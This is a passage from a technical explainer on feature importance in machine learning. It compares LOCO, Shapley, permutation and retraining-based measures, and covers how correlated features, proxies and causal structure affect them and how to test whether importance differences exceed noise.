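Extrapolation is also not an argument against every method that keeps the model fixed, since conditional averaging avoids it too. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, criticise SHAP as well as permutation importance for creating impossible cases, such as retired children. One of their remedies is a restricted shuffle:

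1. Convert each feature to a standard normal scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict feature j from the other features on this scale, and keep the errors of these predictions.
3. Shuffle the errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

In a test on two features with a correlation of 0.95, this method kept the new points within the cloud of real ones, while ordinary shuffling put many far outside it. The new values provably follow the same distribution as the original data if the dependence between the features is itself normal on the converted scale. Real data may not meet this condition.

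They also prove that, for a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance with properly restricted values is twice the upper Sobol' index, the quantity that LOCO importance estimates. In this case, keeping the model fixed therefore gives the same ranking of features as retraining it. The factor of two arises because a shuffled value is a random draw, which adds its own variation to the prediction, whereas the best model without the feature predicts the average. The restricted shuffle also loses much of its computational advantage, because the second step needs a new model for each feature, just as LOCO does.

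### Testing image explanations by retraining

Researchers have also used retraining to test explanations from methods that don't retrain. Many methods for image classifiers produce a map that scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction. One can check a map by blanking out the pixels with the highest scores and seeing how much accuracy the classifier loses, but the classifier has never seen images with blanked-out pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who wrote with Mentch.)

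1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means that the map found more informative pixels.

They first removed pixels at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network was 76.68% accurate on the original images. With 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the modified images still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

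They then tested 18 ways of producing maps on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Three widely used methods, including the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, did no better than removing pixels at random. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and produce a map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these maps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

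Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that the maps explain, but they argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes another explanation method, concludes more cautiously that the test mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, because it uses a series of new models. The example with two copies supports this. A map that correctly gave all the credit to the first copy would do badly, because the retrained model could use the second.

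Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an even simpler counterexample. The outcome equals the first of two independent coin flips. One explanation method correctly names the coin the model uses, even when a bad model uses the second. Another always names the first coin without examining the model. The method that ignores the model gets the better score, because removing the first coin always destroys all the information about the outcome.

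Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. Blurring a map can't add any information about the network, yet blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter before the test improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps remove connected patches, while sharper ones remove scattered pixels that the retrained network can fill in from their neighbours. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after the removal of one random rectangle that covered half of the image.

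Other critics focus on how the test blanks out pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) mentions several studies that found problems with using a fixed replacement value. Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the blanked-out area can reveal the class, and proposed a variant called ROAD to reduce this. Blurring also improved the scores on ROAD, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

These findings cast doubt on the ranking of the methods more than on the need to retrain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels, so the first two methods' higher scores may come partly from the shape of their maps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are along with their scores. It would be fairer to compare each map with random patches of a similar shape than with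 scattered random pixels.

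## Where the readings disagree: features that carry the same information

In the three-feature example, A has a LOCO importance of 0.05, a Shapley importance of 0.232, a single-feature importance of 0.40 and a largest-gain importance of 0.45. All four numbers come from the same eight scores. They differ mainly because A and B share information, and each measure attributes a different amount of it to A.

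### Unique and shared parts

Commonality analysis, developed for linear regression in the 1960s, measures the shared information directly. It splits the full model's R² into a unique part for each feature, which is the feature's LOCO importance, and a shared part for each combination of features.

We can find what A and B share by starting with a model that has only C. Adding A raises R² by 0.45 and adding B raises it by 0.42, but adding both raises it by only 0.47. The sum of the separate gains exceeds the joint gain by 0.40, which is the part A and B share. The same calculation works for the other two pairs, and the part shared by all three features is whatever remains of the 0.57.

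| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.02 |
| C only | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| A and C | −0.01 |
| B and C | 0.00 |
| A, B and C | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.57 |

The proof of Shapley's theorem gives an overlap of 0.36 between A and B, instead of 0.40, because it uses the comparison without C in the model.

When we add a feature to a subset, the gain is the sum of the parts that include the feature but no member of the subset. A's score alone is therefore 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.40, and its gain when added to C is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. LOCO counts none of the shared parts, while single-feature importance counts all of them in full. Shapley importance divides each shared part equally among the features that share it, so A gets 0.05 + 0.40/2 − 0.01/2 − 0.04/3 = 0.232. Largest-gain importance uses A's gain when added to C, which includes the whole 0.40 and leaves out the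 two negative parts because both involve C.

The split gives no reason to prefer any of these measures. It is also too long to serve as an explanation when there are many features, since ten features produce 1,023 parts. Anyone who wants one number per feature has to decide how to assign the shared parts.

### How a shared part can be negative

A shared part is a difference between gains, and it is negative when features add more together than they do separately. In the two-coin example, each coin has a unique part of 1 and the full R² is also 1, so the shared part is −1. The parts therefore can't always be drawn as overlapping areas, because an area can't be negative.

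Negative parts also occur in ordinary linear regression. In the simulation by Janssen and colleagues, X₂ predicts nothing alone, but adding it to a model that contains X₃ raises R² from 0.09 to 0.92. The unique parts are 0.83 for X₂ and 0.92 for X₃, so the shared part is −0.83. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor because it lets the model remove irrelevant variation from X₃.

*Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* predicted people's scores on an emotion recognition test from an intelligence test, a measure of visual sensitivity, and gender, with an R² of 0.17. Intelligence alone accounted for 23% of that R², visual sensitivity alone for 14%, and the part these two shared for another 14%. Every shared part that involved gender was negative, which the researchers took as a sign of suppression.

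A shared part of zero is harder to interpret. B and C may have no information in common, or an equal gain from using them together may cancel their overlap, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### Four cases with correlated features

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that both LOCO and Shapley importance mislead when features are strongly correlated. They use a linear model,

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise,

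and ask how important X₁ is. If every feature has a variance of 1, the four cases are:

| | Coefficients | Features | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | only β is non-zero | independent | β² | β² |
| Case 2 | only β is non-zero | identical | 0 | β²/d |
| Case 3 | β is zero, γ is not | independent | 0 | 0 |
| Case 4 | β is zero, γ is not | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

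Both measures work well when the features are independent. In case 2, X₁ is the only feature in the formula, yet its LOCO importance is zero and its Shapley importance is very small if d is large. In case 4, X₁ isn't in the formula, but its Shapley importance can be large.

The entry for case 4 differs from the paper's, γ²d², which violates the efficiency axiom. Suppose there are ten features and γ is 1. The nine features in the formula are identical, so their sum is nine times any one of them, and the predictable variance is 81. By symmetry the ten features share this equally and get 8.1 each, whereas γ²d² would give X₁ alone 100. A general formula elsewhere in the paper also leads to 8.1, so γ²d² looks like a slip. The slip doesn't affect the objection that X₁ gets credit without being in the formula.

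But the corrected value shows a problem with the objection. If β is 9 in case 2, the outcome is nine times X₁ plus noise. In case 4 it is the sum of nine copies of X₁ plus noise, so the two cases describe the same data, and Shapley importance is 8.1 in both. No measure computed from the data could give X₁ a high score in case 2 and a low one in case 4. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, make the related point that when features are perfectly correlated, one can't tell from the data which of them have non-zero coefficients.

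Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this for case 2. They think the importance of X₁ can't be estimated, though they call this a matter of opinion. They are right if importance means the coefficient. But the predictive value of X₁ is clear in both cases, because X₁ predicts everything that can be predicted, and any of its copies could replace it.

### A proxy that helps only in combination

With strong but imperfect correlation, the data can show which features are in the formula, so the dispute is easier to judge. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example with an interaction. Z and W are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = ZW plus noise. The third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z:

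Q = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)U,

where U is independent noise and ρ is the correlation between Q and Z.

Let v(S) be the reduction in mean squared error. Z alone is useless, because W is as likely to be positive as negative and the best guess for Y stays at 0. W and Q are useless alone for similar reasons, as are Z and Q together. With Z and W, the model can predict ZW, which has a variance of 1. With W and Q, the best guess for Z is ρQ, so the best prediction is ρQW, which has a variance of ρ². The table is therefore

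v(Z, W) = v(Z, W, Q) = 1, v(W, Q) = ρ², and 0 for every other subset.

LOCO gives 1 − ρ² to Z, 1 to W and 0 to Q. For the Shapley importance of Z, only two gains count. Z adds 1 to {W}, with a weight of 1/6, and 1 − ρ² to {W, Q}, with a weight of 1/3, so

φ(Z) = 1/6 + (1 − ρ²)/3 = 1/2 − ρ²/3.

The same calculation gives 1/2 + ρ²/6 for W and ρ²/6 for Q. With ρ = 0.9, the scores are:

| | Z | W | Q |
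|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature importance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO importance | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley importance | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| Largest-gain importance | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Z and W have the same role in the formula, but LOCO scores W five times as high as Z, and Shapley importance scores it nearly three times as high. The scores differ only because the data include Q, a proxy for Z, but no proxy for W.

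### Is credit to a proxy an error?

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that Q's Shapley importance is not an error, because Q does help to predict the outcome when W is available and Z isn't. Cho and Joseph, however, call such credit undesirable. In their example, the outcome equals X₁, and a feature X₂ that has a correlation of ρ with X₁ gets a Shapley importance of ρ²/2. For a correlation of 0.9, X₂ gets 0.405 and X₁ gets 0.595. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this effect "Shapley's joke", but grants that it can be useful for some purposes and is a drawback mainly for detecting spurious features. In a simulation in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a version of SHAP also credited a proxy, while a new index clearly separated the proxy from the features in the formula.

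*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats credit for a feature with a coefficient of zero as a fundamental problem. It also objects that a feature can get a lower Shapley score than another with half its coefficient, which can happen when two correlated features nearly cancel. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have coefficients of 1 and −1 and a correlation of 0.9. Together they contribute a variance of only 0.2, so each gets a score of 0.1, while an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 gets 0.25. These scores are correct as a description of prediction, since removing both X₁ and X₂ would increase the prediction error less than removing the third feature.

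These critics think a feature should get credit only if it appears in the formula for the outcome. It is reasonable to want to know whether it does, but a hospital that records W and can't afford to measure Z would gain 0.81 by recording Q. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) argue that no importance score can reveal more than one type of association. They describe a doctor who wants to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether it is needed for the best possible prediction, and whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it. For Q, the first two answers are no. The third depends on the set, because {Z, W} can replace Q but {W} can't.

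So the credit is an error only if someone takes it to mean that Q is in the formula. A better criticism is that the 0.135 is vague, because it shows that Q is useful alongside some features but not which ones. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley importance for a fairly specific case, where several correlated measurements capture the same underlying thing and the analyst has to divide the credit among them.

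Judging features by the formula can also overlook indirect causes of the outcome. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃ and X₃ affects the outcome, with new noise at every step. Only X₃ is in the formula for the outcome. LOCO gives the three features 0, 0 and 1, while Shapley importance gives them 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. Zheng and Raskutti want to select features that aren't redundant, so they replace Shapley's average gain with the smallest gain, which again gives 0, 0 and 1. That is sensible for selection, but someone looking for a way to change the outcome would be wrong to ignore X₁ and X₂, since they are also causes of it.

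The smallest gain also fails for some interactions. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature that adds nothing to one subset adds nothing to any larger one. In the example with Z, W and Q, each feature adds nothing alone, so the smallest gain in R² is 0 for all three, even though prediction is impossible without W.

### Letting the unique parts decide

One correction keeps the requirement that the scores add up, but divides the shared information unequally. Proportional marginal effects extend Feldman's rule, which gives more weight to some orders of adding features than to others, from linear regression to other models. Cho and Joseph apply them to

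Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃,

where X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and X₂ is independent of both. Shapley importance gives X₃ about 20% of the total, but its proportional marginal effect is only 0.00005%. X₁ and X₃ divide their joint credit in proportion to their squared coefficients, which here is also the ratio of their LOCO scores.

The disadvantage is that small differences between scores can decide which feature gets most of the credit. In the example with A, B and C, Feldman's rule gave A 0.305 and B 0.128, although their scores alone are nearly equal. If a different split of the data swapped the scores of {A, C} and {B, C}, which are 0.55 and 0.52, A would get about 0.15 and B about 0.28. Equal division is less sensitive to such changes.

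With trained models, irrelevant features rarely score exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore select the relevant features first and divide the credit only among those. This also saves computation, since the number of subsets depends on how many features are selected.

### Removing the correlation from LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman drop the requirement that scores add up. They think the importance of feature j in a linear model should be its squared coefficient, βⱼ², whatever its correlation with other features, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. LOCO importance in a linear model is βⱼ² times the part of feature j's variance that the other features can't predict. Normalised LOCO divides by that part, which leaves βⱼ². The division requires one more model per feature, to predict that feature from the rest.

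It also works for Z, W and Q. When ρ is 0.9, the other features leave 0.19 of Z's variance unpredicted, so Z's score becomes 0.19/0.19 = 1. W also gets 1 and Q gets 0, as the critics of proxy credit want. In other nonlinear models, however, correlation can still raise or lower the score.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, any error in the LOCO estimate grows about fivefold, and with a correlation of 0.99 it grows fiftyfold. For exact copies, the score is zero divided by zero. The score also depends on the feature's units. Recording age in months instead of years makes its score 144 times smaller, so an analyst has to put the features on a common scale first. Finally, the divided score no longer measures the accuracy lost without the feature, and that simple meaning was Verdinelli and Wasserman's main argument for LOCO.

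The choice of learner can add bias. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear model in which the feature of interest had a coefficient of 5 and 20 correlated features had coefficients of −2. With standard random forests, normalised LOCO was too low, and the error grew with the correlation. They fixed this by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest only on the regression's residuals.

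Decorrelated LOCO, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, introduced earlier, removes the correlation completely. It is the value that LOCO would have if feature j were independent of the other features and everything else stayed the same. One simple way to estimate it is as follows:

1. Train a model on all the features.
2. Combine each case's value of feature j with the remaining features of every other case, and run the model on all these combinations.
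3. For each set of remaining features, average the predictions over all the values of feature j.
4. Average the squared differences between the predictions and these averages, and divide by the variance of feature j.

In a linear model this again gives βⱼ². But the second step creates cases unlike any in the data, just as shuffling a feature does. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's later simulations, the outcome was 5W plus noise and another feature was 3W² plus noise. When W = 2, the other feature is normally about 12, but the method also combines W = 2 with values near 0. The model had hardly any data for such combinations, and the estimated importance of W was much too low.

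More sophisticated estimators can correct some kinds of bias, but they need an estimate of how densely the data cover each region, and that estimate is least reliable when the correlation is strong. The 2021 paper instead assumes a simpler form for the model, such as a linear effect of feature j plus any function of the others, or first drops the features most correlated with j. Verdinelli and Wasserman later called correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it replaces one distortion with another. They recommend normalised LOCO over the decorrelated version. Their recommendation seems right for moderate correlations, but neither method works for near-copies, where removing the whole group is safer.

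### Passing credit through independent features

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, want the opposite of the critics of proxy credit. They think LOCO is suitable for selecting features, but that an explanation should show every measurement that carries the predictive information, even if several carry the same information. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert the features into new ones that are independent of each other, changing them as little as possible.
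2. Compute the importance of each new feature. Correlation can't distort these scores, because there isn't any.
3. Pass the importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each of them varies with each new one.

For normally distributed features and a linear model, this reproduces an older way of dividing up R². Take Cho and Joseph's example again, where the outcome equals X₁ and X₂ is a proxy with a correlation of 0.9. Each new feature is mostly one of the original features with some of the other mixed in, and the two have importances of 0.718 and 0.282. X₁ gets 0.718 of the first and 0.282 of the second:

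0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595.

X₂ gets the remaining 0.405. These are exactly the Shapley values, so in this example the method gives the proxy as much credit as the measure that Cho and Joseph criticise does.

The scores also depend on how the analyst makes the features independent. In the linear formula, each of two features gets a score that approaches half of the total as their correlation approaches 1. But for exact copies, Du and colleagues choose a conversion in which one new feature is the copied feature itself and the other is pure noise. Each copy then gets the full total. They acknowledge that the method defines a family of measures rather than a single one. The analyst must choose how to measure the size of a change, what distribution the new features should have, and how much randomness to allow in the conversion, and each choice changes what the scores mean.

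The method saves computation because it doesn't train a model for each subset. It helps find all the measurements that carry a signal, but Du and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable.

### Why subset scores can't identify causes

None of these corrections turns importance into causal importance. Grömping's point that an indirect cause can look the same as a by-product in regression coefficients also applies to the whole table of subset scores. If the chain from X₁ to X₃ ran the other way and the outcome still depended on X₃, then X₁ and X₂ would have no effect on the outcome, but with suitable coefficients and noise, every entry in the table would be the same.

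A feature can score highest because the outcome causes it. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticise a model that used health records to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year. It reached an AUC of 0.870, but five of its six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues suspect that the model partly identified patients who already had the condition but no diagnosis on record. In that case, the patients were taking the drugs because of the condition, and stopping them would make it worse.

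That ranking came from a single trained model, but leaving a feature out wouldn't expose the problem either. In their own data on COVID-19 patients, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted admission to intensive care with and without a feature for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission. The AUC was 0.76 with the feature and 0.64 without it, so LOCO would rate ventilation as very important. They conclude that no statistical method can detect this kind of mistake, and that researchers need to work out how each feature relates to the outcome over time. For the blood pressure drugs, that means finding out why a doctor prescribed them.

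## Whether a difference in performance is more than noise

In the three-feature example, removing B lowers R² from 0.57 to 0.55. Such scores, which we have treated as exact so far, vary with the choice of test cases. Another test set might show a drop of 0.04 when B is removed, or a small rise, so an analyst has to decide whether the drop of 0.02 is more than noise.

### What moves a score

Several things besides the feature can move the difference between two scores:

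- The test cases are a sample, and another sample would contain more or fewer of the cases that only one of the two models predicts well.
- The training cases are also a sample. Adding test cases doesn't help with this, because it only measures the same two models more precisely.
- Many learners use random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights. Training such a learner twice on the same columns produces two models with different scores.
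- Settings tuned for the full feature set may not suit a smaller one.

For learners whose results depend on random numbers, the *xplainfi* paper recommends reducing this effect by refitting several times and averaging the results. If the random seed moves each score by about 0.01, it moves the difference between two scores by about 0.014, and averaging ten runs of each model reduces this to about 0.004. Unsuitable settings can push the difference in the same direction every time, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

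### A gap of one point

Suppose a full model and a smaller model trained without the feature classify the same 1,000 test cases. On 60 cases, one model is right and the other is wrong. The full model is right on 35 of these and the smaller model on 25, so the full model's accuracy is one percentage point higher.

The other 940 cases contribute nothing to the difference. Each of the 60 moves it up or down by a thousandth, so its standard error is approximately

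√(0.06/1,000) = 0.0077,

or about 0.8 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points. We can also think of the 60 cases as coin tosses. A fair coin tossed 60 times gives a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about one time in four. A one-point gap would need about 2,300 test cases before the interval excluded zero, if the models still differed on 6% of them.

This calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. It treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out how much their performance would vary if they were trained on different cases.

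### The best of 1,024 scores

Ten features give 1,024 subsets, and the highest score among the resulting models usually overstates that model's true accuracy. Suppose all 1,024 models have the same true accuracy and any two differ in correctness on 6% of the 1,000 test cases. If the sampling errors in their scores, apart from any error common to all the models, behave like independent normal variables, the best score will be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy on average. The model with that score will therefore tend to score lower on new cases. Scoring it again on cases not used to choose it avoids this bias.

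Selection affects some measures of importance more than others, and a measure that takes a maximum needs more data than one that takes an average. With ten features, largest-gain importance takes the highest of 512 gains. If each gain has a standard error of 0.8 points and the errors are independent, a useless feature would get a largest gain of more than two points. Shapley importance averages the same 512 gains, and under the same assumptions its standard error would be only about 0.12 points. In practice, averaging helps less than this because the models share training and test cases, so their errors aren't independent.

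Testing many features can also produce false positives. If 20 features are all useless and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, one will appear useful on average. The *xplainfi* paper suggests two kinds of correction. In exploratory work, it's often enough to limit the expected share of false positives among the features declared important, commonly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In confirmatory work, where a single false positive is a serious problem, the stricter Bonferroni–Holm correction limits the chance of getting any.

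### What an interval covers

An interval for LOCO importance can describe two particular trained models, the learner that produced them, or the population. These need different calculations.

Lei and colleagues choose the narrowest target, the median excess error of one trained model over another on held-out cases. If this median is zero, each excess error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the signs behave like coin tosses. By the same reasoning, with 100 held-out cases, the range from the 40th to the 61st smallest excess error contains the median with a probability of about 96%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

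The guarantee is strong but covers only a limited claim. Two models that differ only in their random seed also make different errors, and with enough test cases an interval for their difference will usually exclude zero, so such an interval doesn't show that the feature caused the difference. The median difference can also be near zero even when a feature greatly helps a few cases. For example, a marker for a rare disease might greatly improve predictions for only 5% of patients.

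To make claims about the learner, the analyst has to train it on several samples. One option is to draw 25 random splits, each with 90% of the cases for training, and compute LOCO on each. An ordinary t-test would treat the 25 results as independent, although any two of the training sets share most of their cases. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that replaces the factor 1/25 in the variance with 1/25 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test cases to training cases. This makes the standard error about 1.9 times as large. The *xplainfi* software offers this test for LOCO, but according to the paper, nobody has examined it explicitly for that purpose.

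Williamson and colleagues, in work published in 2021 and 2023, aim at population importance, the gap between the best possible predictors with and without the feature. Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, restate their result for squared error. With n cases, the estimate is approximately normal around the true importance, with a standard error of σⱼ/√n, where

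σⱼ² = Var(ε² − ε₋ⱼ²).

Here ε is the error of the best predictor with all the features and ε₋ⱼ is the error of the best one without feature j.

In the example, again with an outcome variance of 100, removing B raises the mean squared error from 43 to 45. Assuming normal errors, the formula gives a σⱼ of about 19, or 0.19 on the scale of R². With 100 cases, the 95% interval for B's importance runs from −0.02 to 0.06, so B might be useless. With 1,000 cases, it runs from 0.008 to 0.032. C's importance of 0.15 is clear even with 100 cases, where its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.26.

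The formula has no term for the trained models' mistakes because the best predictor has the lowest possible error, so a small departure from it raises the error only slightly. If a model's predictions typically differ from the best predictor's by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, its R² falls by only 0.01. As the number of cases grows, this loss becomes negligible next to the sampling error, provided that the models approach the best predictors fast enough. But with 1,000 cases, a loss of 0.01 is larger than the standard error for B, which is 0.006. Unless the full model and the smaller one lose similar amounts of R², the interval will be in the wrong place.

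An interval meant for the population can also fail completely if the learner never approaches the best predictor. In the earlier example with X₁ and its square, a learner that fits only straight lines loses all its accuracy when the square is removed. Lei and colleagues' interval would correctly show a large loss for those two models, but an interval meant for the population would show a large loss too, even though the true importance is zero.

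Cross-fitting lets the analyst use every case for both training and testing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the cases into, say, five parts.
2. Train the full model and the smaller model on four parts, and compute their errors on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the test set.
4. Average the differences over all the cases.

Every case contributes to both training and testing, but no model predicts a case it trained on. This requires five times as much training, and the result doesn't describe any single pair of models.

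### When the true importance is zero

The normal approximation fails when feature j is useless, which is the situation that matters most for a test. The best predictor with the feature and the best predictor without it are then the same function, so ε and ε₋ⱼ are equal for every case, their squares cancel, and σⱼ is zero. In theory, the estimate therefore has no spread on its usual scale. The remaining variation is the chance difference between two trained models, which isn't normally distributed.

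A small example shows what it looks like. Suppose the outcome is pure noise with mean zero and variance σ², and a useless feature has mean zero and variance 1. A linear regression without an intercept, fitted to n cases, gives the feature a coefficient of Z₁σ/√n, where Z₁ is a standard normal variable that depends on the training cases. On n new cases, the estimated LOCO importance is approximately

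(σ²/n)(2Z₁Z₂ − Z₁²),

where Z₂ is another standard normal variable, which depends on the test cases. With 1,000 cases, this is typically a few thousandths of the outcome's variance or less. It is skewed, and its average is slightly negative because the useless coefficient makes predictions worse. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would declare this feature useful only about 2.5% of the time. With another learner, the error could go in the other direction.

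Williamson and colleagues repair the test by splitting the sample. They score the full model on one set of cases and the smaller model on another. The two sets of errors no longer cancel, so the variance is approximately

Var(ε²)/n₁ + Var(ε₋ⱼ²)/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two sets. This stays above zero even for a useless feature, and the chance differences between the models become small beside it.

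This repair makes the estimates much less precise, because it tests the two models on different cases, and comparing them on the same cases removes most of the noise. With 1,000 test cases split in half, the standard error for B's importance rises from 0.006 to about 0.04, twice the importance, though C's importance of 0.15 would still stand out. Getting the original precision back would take about 44 times as many cases.

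*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) confirms that splitting the cases substantially reduces power, the chance of detecting a feature that matters. It also describes an alternative by Verdinelli and Wasserman, who keep the cases together but add an artificial term to the variance and use Chebyshev's inequality instead of the normal distribution. The inequality holds for any distribution, but it widens a 95% interval from about 2 standard errors on each side to about 4.5.

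### Other tests for the same question

These difficulties have led researchers to look for tests that don't subtract two prediction errors. Zheng and Raskutti compare LOCO with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters introduced:

1. Predict the outcome from all the features except j, and keep the errors.
2. Predict feature j from the same features, and keep those errors too.
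3. Multiply the two errors for each case and average the products.

If feature j carries no further information about the outcome, the average of the products should be close to zero. The individual products still vary from case to case, so this test doesn't have LOCO's problem at zero.

Zheng and Raskutti judge a measure by its standard deviation relative to its average when the feature matters. They prove that GCM always does better than LOCO in a linear model. Their formula implies that LOCO needs twice as many cases as GCM for the same relative precision when the feature is independent, normally distributed and contributes as much variance as the noise. As the feature gets weaker, LOCO needs closer to four times as many.

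However, GCM can miss a feature that strongly affects the outcome. If the outcome is X² plus noise and X is symmetric around zero, high outcomes occur equally often with positive and negative values of X, so the average product is zero. LOCO with a flexible learner would easily detect X. GCM also requires training 2p models, while LOCO requires p + 1.

Both patterns appeared in simulations with 1,000 cases and 20 features, eight of which mattered. With boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the previous ones), GCM generally found more of the relevant features than LOCO when the outcome was a sum of nonlinear effects, except those with a quadratic or cosine effect. When the outcome depended on products of features, every method missed most of them. In another simulation, a useless feature was correlated with a relevant one. GCM found the relevant feature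 at every level of correlation, while LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead keep one trained model and replace the values of feature j in two ways. The first predicts j from the other features and adds a randomly chosen prediction error from another case. The second does the same but also uses the outcome to predict j. If j adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, the outcome doesn't help predict j, so both replacements follow the same distribution and the model should predict equally well with either. If j does add information, the second replacement will be closer to the real value and the model will predict better with it. A paired test on the model's two sets of errors then gives a p-value.

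This comparison doesn't need separate test cases, so the model can train on all the data. In one experiment with 300 cases and 50 features, boosted trees reached an R² of 0.91 when they trained on all the cases and 0.886 when some were set aside. The LOCO tests had little power in this experiment. The sample-splitting version also had a higher false positive rate than its stated level, because its guarantee holds only for large samples. The new test found more features while controlling false positives.

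The evidence comes from the new test's inventors, but LOCO's low power agrees with the arithmetic for B. The new test's exact guarantee assumes the analyst knows the true average of j given the other variables. For estimated averages, the inventors prove only that the two sets of errors become similar as the data grow, and they conjecture the rest. Neither this test nor GCM measures how much accuracy a hospital would lose without a feature, so they can replace LOCO as a test but not as a measure of that loss.

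### Useless features that improve predictions

A valid test shows only that the model does better with the feature. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, found that adding columns of random numbers can also make a model do better.

They simulated 100 cases with five relevant features and added up to 250 columns of noise. The learner was bagging, which averages decision trees trained on random resamples of the data. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. At a ratio of 0.01, where the best possible R² is also about 0.01, the error on new cases kept falling as they added noise columns. With about 25 noise columns, bagging beat the best random forest trained on the original five features. At a ratio of 0.14, where the best possible R² is 0.12, the error fell until they had added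 about 50 noise columns and then began to rise. Noise columns that were correlated with the real features, but had no further information about the outcome, also reduced the error at higher ratios.

This happens because flexible trees overfit weak signals. When a tree can also split on noise columns, it relies less on each real feature, and averaging over many trees then shrinks the predictions towards the mean. Kobak and colleagues had also proved that adding very many noise columns of low variance to a linear regression has the same effect as ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the coefficients. Adding noise columns therefore works like changing a setting of the learner.

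Mentch and Zhou also tried bagging with noise columns on 14 real datasets, tuning the number of noise columns and their correlation with the original features. They made prediction harder by adding noise to the outcome, and in 12 of the datasets, bagging with noise columns soon outperformed ordinary bagging as this noise increased.

They then applied Williamson and colleagues' test, with 500 training cases and a separate set of 1,000 test cases for each of the two models. At the 5% level, the noise columns should have tested as important about 5% of the time. When the signal was weak and they removed many noise columns together, this happened nearly 30% of the time. Sample splitting doesn't prevent this, because it corrects the variance of the difference, and here the difference is real.

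The noise columns did improve the model, so Mentch and Zhou don't conclude that the test is wrong. The mistake is to infer that the columns must therefore carry information about the outcome. They suggest asking whether a feature improves predictions more than a random substitute would. When they replaced the noise columns with new ones from the same distribution instead of dropping them, the false positive rate stayed near 5%. But the substitute has to match the original's distribution, including its correlation with the other features. When the original columns were correlated with a real feature and the substitutes were independent of it, the test rejected very often, and more often when the signal was stronger. Shuffling a column also breaks its correlation with the other features, so a shuffled copy isn't a safe substitute.

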